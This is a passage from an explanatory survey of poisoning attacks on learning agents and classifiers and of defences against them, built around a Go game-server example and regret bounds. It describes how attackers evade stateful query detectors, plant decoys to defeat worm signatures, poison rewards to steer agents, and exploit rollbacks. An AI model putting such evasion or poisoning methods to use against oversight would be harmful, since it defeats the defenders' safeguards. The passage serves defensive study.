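One filter rejects examples whose measurements are too large. This filter is weak because the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs grows only with log(λ/ε), where λ is the size of the target classifier's weights and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to that classifier, so getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples. A stricter limit slows the attacker, but it also rejects clean examples and slows learning.

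The *Slab* filter did better. It uses clean data to find the average example of each class, μ₊ and μ₋, and accepts an example x with label y only if

|(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

One filter discards examples that lie too far from the average of their own class, measured along the direction that separates the two classes. An attacker can still get examples through that are unusual in other directions. The filter also needs clean data to start with.

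Another of the four is most like the game server. The attacker chooses the examples, but a trusted person or program labels them, just as a stranger chooses moves but the server records the true result. Correct labels were enough to stop the attacker in some problems, but in others the attacker could still move the classifier to the target quickly by choosing which correctly labelled examples it received.

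The filters worked well when the two classes were far apart and had few features, but less well on harder problems, where the classes lay close together. Go is probably one of these harder problems, since one stone can decide whether a ring survives.

### Watching for an attacker's search

A defender can also look at how a player behaves over many games or queries. The system that Chen and colleagues built for image classifiers, described earlier, looks for accounts that send many similar queries. The researchers set its alarm to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Two standard attacks set it off 288 and 6,377 times on average before they succeeded. The researchers then disguised the queries, and their most effective disguise still set off 97 alarms. If the attacker loses an account with each alarm, one successful attack takes nearly a hundred accounts.

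*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later showed how attackers can evade such systems. The attacker uses rejections and bans to learn how different two queries must be to avoid an alarm, then keeps its queries that far apart. Against the four defences tested, including Chen's, this raised the success rate of the best attacks from near zero to almost 100%. Feng and colleagues also point out that fake accounts can be so cheap that banning them achieves little.

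The newest version uses the classifier's answers as well as the queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, explain that a security camera may send hundreds of similar images without attacking anything, but an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the sequence of answers. Their system detected up to 100% of attacks, including those using Feng's method, and raised false alarms in at most 6% of cases. If 10 of 1,010 players were attackers, a system with those rates could flag all 10 attackers and up to 60 innocent players.

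Such a system can't detect an attacker who practises elsewhere. Anyone can download KataGo, train an adversary against it at home and then use the finished attack on the server. The system also wasn't designed to choose training data. It may flag a player who is searching for a weakness, but that player's games are the ones in which the weakness is most likely to appear. An operator who bans the player and deletes the games loses the chance to learn from them. It would be better to keep the games out of automatic training and examine them separately.

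### Undoing false readings

A defender can try to repair a suspicious record instead of discarding it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) presents an inversion defence for agents like the network defender described earlier. The network in this study had 100 machines. In the strongest attack, the intruder could make two healthy machines look compromised and two compromised machines look healthy at each step.

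The intruder chooses the false readings δ that make the agent's best action look as bad as possible. The defence tries to reverse this. It takes the action a′ that the agent currently prefers, given the readings s′ + δ, and searches for the changes δ′ that make this action look as good as possible:

δ′ = argmax Q(s′ + δ + δ′, a′)

If the search works perfectly, δ′ = −δ, which restores the true readings. The agent can then learn from the repaired record alone or together with the unrepaired one.

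The defence cut the share of runs in which the intruder captured the critical server from almost 100% to an average of less than 30%. It still helped when the assumed number of false readings was too high or too low. When there was no attack, it usually didn't stop the agent from learning the best actions. However, it slowed training considerably because it had to account for every machine in the network. The researchers' earlier defence, which raised some rewards by 5%, worked poorly on this larger network.

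Han and colleagues didn't test the inversion defence against an intruder who knew about it. One possible weakness is that the defence relies on the agent's current preferences. If an intruder has already taught the agent to prefer a bad action, the repairs may make that action look even better.

On the game server, the board position is accurate and needs no repair. The inversion defence would replace it with a false position that makes the agent's preferred move look better, which could hide the weakness the game had exposed.

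### Accurate samples that mislead

Attackers poisoned worm detectors with accurate data. A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. Polygraph, a detector from the mid-2000s, collected samples of a worm, looked for byte patterns that they all shared, and used these patterns as a *signature* to block further copies.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked Polygraph with harmless traffic designed to look suspicious, so that it would be mistaken for worm samples. Polygraph reportedly still worked when 80% of its samples were harmless traffic included by accident, but it failed when 50% were harmless traffic designed by an attacker.

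Accurate labels didn't solve the problem. In *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006), every sample really is a copy of the worm, but the attacker adds useless patterns as decoys. Each copy includes each of α decoys with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ decoys have appeared in every copy by chance, so Polygraph includes them in the signature. A new copy escapes if it lacks any one of them, which happens with probability

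1 − p^(αpˢ)

If a worm has 400 decoys and each copy includes each decoy with probability 0.995, about 242 decoys remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the signature misses 70% of new copies. In one simulation, the signature generator Polygraph could stop an ordinary worm after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, but a worm using attacks of this kind reached 33%.

Hamsa, a rival system, reduced the damage with a different learning rule. It stopped adding patterns to a signature once the signature caused few enough false alarms, and it missed only 5% of new copies under the same attack. Newsome and colleagues describe other ways to mislead Hamsa.

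*Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) showed that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make mistakes, even if every label is correct. If a signature has n parts and the attacker makes r patterns look equally plausible for each part, the learner will make at least n log₂ r mistakes. With n = 5 and r = 8, that is 15 mistakes. In the same example, the attacker can cause 35 missed attacks if the system must never block legitimate traffic, or 32,767 false alarms if it must never miss an attack.

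These figures are for worm signatures, but a poison filter that learns from experience is also a classifier facing an adversary, so an operator who insists on never accepting poison will probably discard many useful attacks. The bounds are weaker when the parts of a signature rarely appear together in normal traffic, so learning may work well against attacks that look very different from ordinary use.

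Newsome and colleagues recommended using learning algorithms with proven limits on their mistakes and training on samples that don't come from the attacker. They also recommended running the vulnerable program on each sample to see which parts of the sample cause the break-in. This excludes decoys, which have no effect on the break-in.

Similarly, when a stranger's trick works, the game server's operator could take the position from that game and have the agent find the best reply through its own search and self-play. The stranger would then supply only the position, and the agent wouldn't learn from the stranger's moves. KataGo's developers did this with positions they had picked by hand. A stranger who loses on purpose would gain much less, because the agent would find in self-play that the bad move loses against a better opponent.

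This approach uses more computing power than learning directly from the game, and it works only if self-play can find the right reply. A stranger could still crowd out normal positions by supplying many unusual ones. The operator also needs an accurate simulator, which is easy to build for Go but not for a conversation with a user or an attack on a real network.

### Limiting each source

Spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, according to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Drawing on Google's experience, Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user.

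If the game server learns from at most 10 rounds per account, an attacker who needs 41 rounds to turn the agent away from action A has to use five accounts. The table shows how this number depends on the way the agent averages A's rewards.

| How the agent averages | Rounds of 0 before it switches to B | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, after 60 honest rounds | 41 | 5 |
| Plain average, after 600 honest rounds | 401 | 41 |
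| Learning rate of 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of 0.0001 | About 5,100 | About 510 |

The limit gives no protection to an agent that learns from five rounds. For the other agents, it delays useful lessons as much as harmful ones. If one stranger finds a real weakness in A and exploits it hundreds of times, the agent in the first row won't change its policy until four more accounts have used the same trick.

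The protection also depends on the price of an account. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses. An operator could require a payment or a phone number, but that would also turn away some honest players.

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent versions of a learner to limit the influence of individual examples, but they didn't test this. The average would also include versions from before the agent learned to resist an attack, so it would keep some of the old weakness.

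### Mixing in trusted data

An operator can reduce forgetting and limit strangers' influence on what the agent learns by adding games against trusted opponents, or self-play, to every round of training. Suppose trusted games provide a share m of the agent's records of action A, and A always earns 1 in them. Even if A earns 0 in every other game, its average is m. If m is above 0.6, strangers can never make the agent switch to B.

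Untrusted data can't change the agent's policy even when it is accurate. If every real opponent has learned to beat A, the agent will keep playing A and earn nothing, because A still works in the trusted games. Someone therefore has to decide that the new attack is genuine and add it to the trusted data before the agent can learn from it.

Old data isn't necessarily safe. Polygraph proposed using normal traffic recorded well before a worm appeared, so that the worm couldn't be in it. Newsome and colleagues showed that a patient attacker could plant decoys in normal traffic and use them in a worm later. A stranger could likewise play misleading games for months before trying to profit from them.

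### Testing updates and rolling them back

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new version with the previous one before release. In a *dark launch*, the new version processes real traffic but its decisions have no effect, so engineers can see where the two versions disagree. The new version should then pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal cases. Bursztein doesn't give figures for how well these tests work.

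For the agent on the game server, the equivalent is a set of opponents held out of its training. They should include ordinary players and the adversaries that beat earlier versions. If the agent normally wins half its games against an opponent, the operator needs about 1,100 test games against that opponent for a fall to 47% to be twice the standard error. The operator should also compare each version with the original, not just the previous one. If the tests allow a fall of one percentage point per update, the agent's win rate could fall by 20 points over 20 updates without failing a test.

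While the tests run, the old version stays in use with its weakness unfixed. A stranger who can exploit it to win a game every ten minutes could win 144 games during a day of testing. Shorter tests would reduce these losses but miss more faults.

Even long tests can miss a fault that appears only in situations the attacker chose. If the fault affects one ordinary game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of never triggering it. A defender could train new adversaries to search for such faults, but the experiments on KataGo show that this search can take a lot of compute.

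If an operator discovers poison after release, the simplest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version of the agent. The operator must have kept old versions and know roughly when the poisoning began. Rolling back a month removes that month's poison, but also everything useful the agent learned in that time. The operator can then retrain the agent on the remaining records, but those may contain few unpoisoned examples of the actions it had learned to avoid.

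A rollback also restores weaknesses that training had fixed since the earlier version. An attacker who knows this could deliberately make the poisoning obvious, wait for the operator to restore the old version, and then reuse an attack that had stopped working.

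## What can theory guarantee when some experience is corrupted?

Theory can guarantee that an agent's total loss grows no faster than the amount of corrupted experience, as long as the normal environment stays the same. If attackers take part in a constant share of games, no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss shrinks to zero. These guarantees mostly cover performance against ordinary opponents, and an agent can satisfy them without learning to beat its attackers.

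### Counting corrupted episodes

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) proved an early guarantee for agents facing an adversary who can change both the rewards and the transitions between states. The agent plays a series of episodes, such as games. Most episodes follow the same fixed probabilities, but in C of them the adversary can choose the rewards and transitions freely. The agent knows neither C nor which episodes are corrupted.

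*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) defines C as the total size of the adversary's changes, so a small change to an episode counts for less than a large one. The paper assumes that a single clean environment underlies every episode, and its main result covers environments with a limited number of situations and actions. The adversary can study all earlier episodes but must choose its changes before the next one begins. Regret compares the agent's policies with the best policy for the clean environment.

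Under these assumptions, Wei and colleagues' algorithm has a regret over T episodes of order

√T + C

The agent doesn't need to know C. If the reward for each episode lies between 0 and 1, the bound over T = 10,000 episodes is √T + C = 100 + C, ignoring constants. With C = 50, the bound is 150, or 0.015 per episode, compared with 0.01 without corruption. With C = 1,000, the bound is 1,100, and corruption contributes 0.1 per episode to it.

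Wei and colleagues summarize the earlier bound from Lykouris and colleagues as (1 + C)√T + C². With C = 50, the bound is 7,600 out of a possible 10,000. With C = 100, it exceeds 10,000, so it guarantees nothing.

The constants also matter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, give a bound that includes the number of situations S and actions A:

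√(SAT) + S²A + CSA

With ten situations, two actions and C = 50, this comes to about 1,650 over 10,000 episodes, eleven times the figure without constants. Go has so many possible positions that a bound of this kind is useless for an agent that learns about each position separately.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to C. Suppose an agent has ten actions and an attacker can falsify 50 rewards. If the agent tries an action fewer than 50 times, every reward it has seen from that action could be false, and it might never learn that the action is the best one. To rule this out, the agent has to try each of the ten actions at least 50 times, so it spends at least 450 tries on actions that aren't the best.

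The limit is stricter if the agent doesn't know C and the attacker sees each action before deciding whether to falsify its result. No algorithm can then keep its regret to order √T + C for every C. Any corruption term that doesn't depend on T must grow at least as fast as C².

A stranger on the game server is the weaker kind of attacker in Wei and colleagues' result. The stranger sees each move before replying, but could choose a complete strategy for replying before the game starts, and the theory treats that strategy as a single change to the environment. Someone who intercepts the scores after each move is the stronger kind of attacker.

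### Allowing for corruption in the estimates

Many learning algorithms explore by adding a bonus to the estimated value of any action they haven't tried often. The bonus reflects how much the true value might exceed the estimate, and it shrinks as the agent tries the action more. Corruption-robust algorithms make the bonus larger. Leaving out constants and the length of an episode, Lykouris and colleagues use a bonus of about

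√(1/N) + C/N

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation. The first term allows for chance. The second allows for an attacker who controlled C of the N records, since C false rewards between 0 and 1 can move an average by at most C/N.

This would have helped the agent that gave up action A after 41 hostile rounds. A's average had fallen to 0.594 after 101 tries. If the agent allows for C = 50, it adds a bonus of 50/101, or about 0.5, so A could still be worth 1, the highest possible reward. B's average is 0.6, and its bonus shrinks with each try until, after 125 tries, B could be worth at most 0.6 + 50/125 = 1. After that, A looks better. The agent therefore tries B at most about 125 times and loses 0.4 each time, for a total loss of 50 points, which equals C, as the bound suggests.

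An agent that allowed for C = 1,000 could try B 2,500 times and lose 1,000 points, even if nobody attacked it. To avoid choosing one value of C in advance, Wei and colleagues run several learners side by side, each allowing for twice as much corruption as the last. In each episode the agent picks one learner at random, and it picks the more cautious ones less often, so they are exposed to only a small part of the corruption. If a less cautious learner earns clearly less than a more cautious one, its value of C is probably too low, and the algorithm drops it.

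Large problems need learners that generalise between situations. When rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features, Wei and colleagues achieve regret of order √T + C only with an algorithm that needs too much computation to be practical. Their efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1 + C)T), which is about 710 for C = 50 and 3,160 for C = 1,000.

Later work has improved some of these results:

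- Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, prove a bound of order √T + C for agents that learn a model of their environment. Their method gives less weight to records about which the model is uncertain, so that a few false ones can't distort it much.
- Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study repeated single choices, or *bandits*, against an attacker who sees each choice first. Algorithms such as EXP3 divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, so falsifying the reward of an action chosen 1% of the time has a hundredfold effect. Their algorithm overcomes this and nearly matches the best possible bound, but it needs to know C.

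### Protection against attackers or learning from them?

In these results, attacks count as corruption. On the game server, the clean environment would be the ordinary players, and the best policy would be the one that does best against them, so an agent could meet the bound and still lose every game against an attacker.

The larger bonus also makes the agent slower to learn from genuine experience. If strangers have found a real weakness in A, an agent that allows for C = 50 will treat the first 50 losses as possible poison. A's highest plausible value falls below 1 only after those losses, and the agent then gradually turns to B. Giving less weight to uncertain records has the same drawback.

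An operator could instead treat attackers as part of the environment the agent should learn about. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, do this for environments where an adversary controls what happens at a few fixed steps of each episode. An example is a communication network with one vulnerable router. They compare the agent with the best policy for the transitions that occurred, so the agent must learn to respond to the adversary.

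If the adversary controls Λ consecutive steps in episodes of length H, one of their algorithms has a regret of order

H√(T(SA)^(Λ+1))

With ten situations and two actions, the bound becomes useful after about 400 episodes if the adversary controls one step, and after about 64 million if it controls five. Earlier researchers had shown that regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode when the adversary controls every transition. In Go, the opponent makes half of the moves, so this approach offers little help unless the agent is measured against an easier benchmark. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe earlier work that uses the value of the game under perfect play as that benchmark.

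### Attackers who never leave

A fixed C is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who runs out of money or accounts, but on a public server new attackers may keep arriving. If they play 1% of the games, C is 0.01T and grows as long as the agent stays in use. The table shows the average regret per episode when total regret is √T + C, ignoring constants.

| Episodes | C fixed at 50 | Attackers in 1% of episodes | Attackers in 10% of episodes |
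|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The average falls towards zero if C is fixed, but with a constant share of attackers it levels off at that share, however long the agent learns.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, show that a better algorithm can't remove this floor. Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, and can rewrite any reward or next situation in a share ε of the episodes. They compare this to a hostile chatbot user, who controls everything the chatbot experiences during their conversation. For any algorithm, there is an environment in which it has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to find a policy within

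ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best possible return. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.05, when the highest possible expected return is 10. The proof uses two similar environments that need different policies. The attacker can make either one look like the other, so the agent can't tell which it is in, even with unlimited data.

Known algorithms don't reach this limit. If the attacker can change rewards only within fixed bounds, natural policy gradient, a standard method, gets within order √ε of the best return. Zhang and colleagues developed a filtered version that tolerates false rewards of any size, but it is only guaranteed to get within order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, these gaps are 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors. The filtered version doesn't require ε as an input, and a neural-network version also performed well on simulated robots.

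### Which environments resist reward poisoning?

These limits describe the worst environment an agent might face. Some environments are much harder to poison, even when the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm. The exact test from Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues identifies such environments when rewards and transitions depend linearly on features.

The test is a *convex quadratic programme*, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. It finds the largest margin by which false rewards for other actions could put the target policy ahead. If that margin is positive, the attacker can succeed with a total change that grows more slowly than T.

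The choice between A and B can fall on either side of this boundary. Suppose the agent learns a separate number for each action, 1 for A and 0.6 for B. The attacker can lower A's number to 0.5 without affecting B's. The agent then switches to B, and the attacker rarely has to act again.

Now suppose the agent learns a single number θ, whose true value is 1, and values A at θ and B at 0.6θ. To make B look better than A, the attacker would have to make the agent's estimate of θ negative. But each true reward of 0.6 from B moves the estimate back towards 1. The attacker would therefore have to keep falsifying B's rewards for as long as it wanted the agent to play B, so the total corruption would grow in proportion to T.

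The second agent resists because it can infer something about A from what it learns about B. That helps only if the two actions really are related this way. The test is also specific to one target policy, so an environment that resists one harmful policy may not resist another.

### Working backwards from the attack

An agent can also use what it knows about an attacker's method. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an agent that sees only the poisoned rewards. The agent assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that would put the target policy ahead by a certain margin, with the size of the change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

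Suppose A is truly worth 1 and B 0.6, and the attacker wants B to look better by 0.1. The smallest change lowers A by 0.25 and raises B by the same amount, so the agent sees 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. An undefended agent plays B and earns 0.6.

A defended agent allows for possible tampering by treating the true rewards as 0.75 + α for A and 0.85 − α for B, where α is unknown and at least zero. If it plays each action half the time, α cancels out and it earns 0.8 on average. This is the highest average it can guarantee, and it halves the damage.

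The defence lowers the agent's reward when nobody has attacked. If A really is worth 0.75 and B 0.85, the agent earns 0.8 instead of 0.85. The agent must also set an upper limit on the attacker's possible margin. If the limit is too low, the agent treats the poisoned rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy. An attacker who knows the limit can choose a larger margin, although this requires larger changes to the rewards. In a simulated navigation task, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. The defence did significantly better than the target policy as long as its limit was high enough.

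Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the agent learn which limit to use. In each of T rounds, the attacker picks a margin and the defender picks a setting. The defender computes a policy from the poisoned rewards, then finds out how well it did on the true ones. The attacker has an unlimited budget and learns from earlier rounds. Using EXP3 to choose among D settings, the defender's regret is at most of order

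√(TD ln D)

With five settings and 10,000 rounds, that is about 280, or 0.028 per round. Like ordinary regret, this figure doesn't account for how the attacker would have responded to a different setting. Nika and colleagues also prove that regret can grow in proportion to T when a defence ignores the poisoned rewards or the attacker's method.

Both defences assume that the attacker rewrites a table of rewards in a known way, which a stranger who can only play games doesn't do. After every round, Nika and colleagues' defender also needs a true score that the attacker can't alter.

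### Checking a few rewards

Reliable scores may be hard to get, but an agent might not need many of them. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies bandits in which an attacker sees each action and can falsify its reward. A good algorithm normally has regret of order log T over T rounds. The attacker can make the algorithm fail by replacing the reward with 0 whenever the agent picks any action but the target. The agent soon stops trying the other actions, so the attacker needs only about log T false rewards.

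The agent can recover by checking a similar number of rewards through a channel the attacker can't reach. In one version, it checks the rewards while comparing the actions, then commits to the best one. False rewards don't affect this choice, however many there are. The number of checks grows with log T, so going from 10,000 rounds to a million raises it by only about half.

This result requires the agent to be able to make more checks if it needs them. With a hard limit of B checks, Rangi and colleagues achieve a regret of order

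min{C, T/√B}

against an attacker who has to act before seeing the agent's choice. For T = 10,000, C = 1,000 and B = 2,500, that is 200 instead of 1,000. If the number of checks has a hard limit that grows more slowly than T, and the attacker's budget is unlimited, full recovery is impossible.

A company that trains a language model on users' ratings could use this idea by having its own staff check a sample of the ratings. On the game server, the scores are already accurate, and the operator needs to check whether the opponents are typical. The nearest equivalent is to test A and B against trusted players, but these tests, like trusted training games, would miss a real weakness that only attackers know.

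### Certificates for fixed datasets

The guarantees described so far limit an agent's total loss. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers a more specific guarantee for agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded episodes. It gives the number of episodes an attacker could have changed without affecting the agent's action in a given situation.

COPA assigns each episode to a group based only on that episode's contents. It trains a separate policy on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one episode affects only one group, so K such changes can alter at most K votes. Each altered vote can reduce the leading action's lead over the runner-up by two, so the leading action still wins if its lead is greater than 2K.

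Suppose 50 policies vote, with 35 choosing a safe move and 15 choosing to extend a ring of stones. Nine changes cannot alter the result, because even if they altered nine votes, the safe move would still lead 26 to 24. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups.

COPA can also certify a minimum total reward. It works out which actions an attacker could cause in each situation, follows every path those actions could lead to, and finds the lowest total reward. In some situations, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong, the winning action leads by only a few votes. COPA can then add up votes from several recent time steps, since a good action often stays good for a short time.

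The certificate assumes that changing one episode leaves the others unchanged, which isn't true of an agent that gathers its own data. If a poisoned game changes the agent's next move, it can also change later games, and those may go into any of the groups. One poisoned game could then influence all 50 policies. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most existing certificates assume an attacker who changes the dataset before training begins, while an attacker who acts during learning can watch the results and adapt. COPA also assumes that nobody attacks the agent after training.

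An operator could get part of the benefit by freezing the agent while it collects a batch of games, then training on the batch as a fixed dataset. The certificate would cover that one update, but an attacker could still poison a few games in every batch, and the certificates wouldn't show how far the policy might drift over many updates.

The vote also limits what the agent can learn from real attacks. If ordinary games lead 35 of the 50 policies to extend a ring and 15 to play safe, adding nine games that expose the danger won't change the result, for the same reason that nine poisoned games can't.
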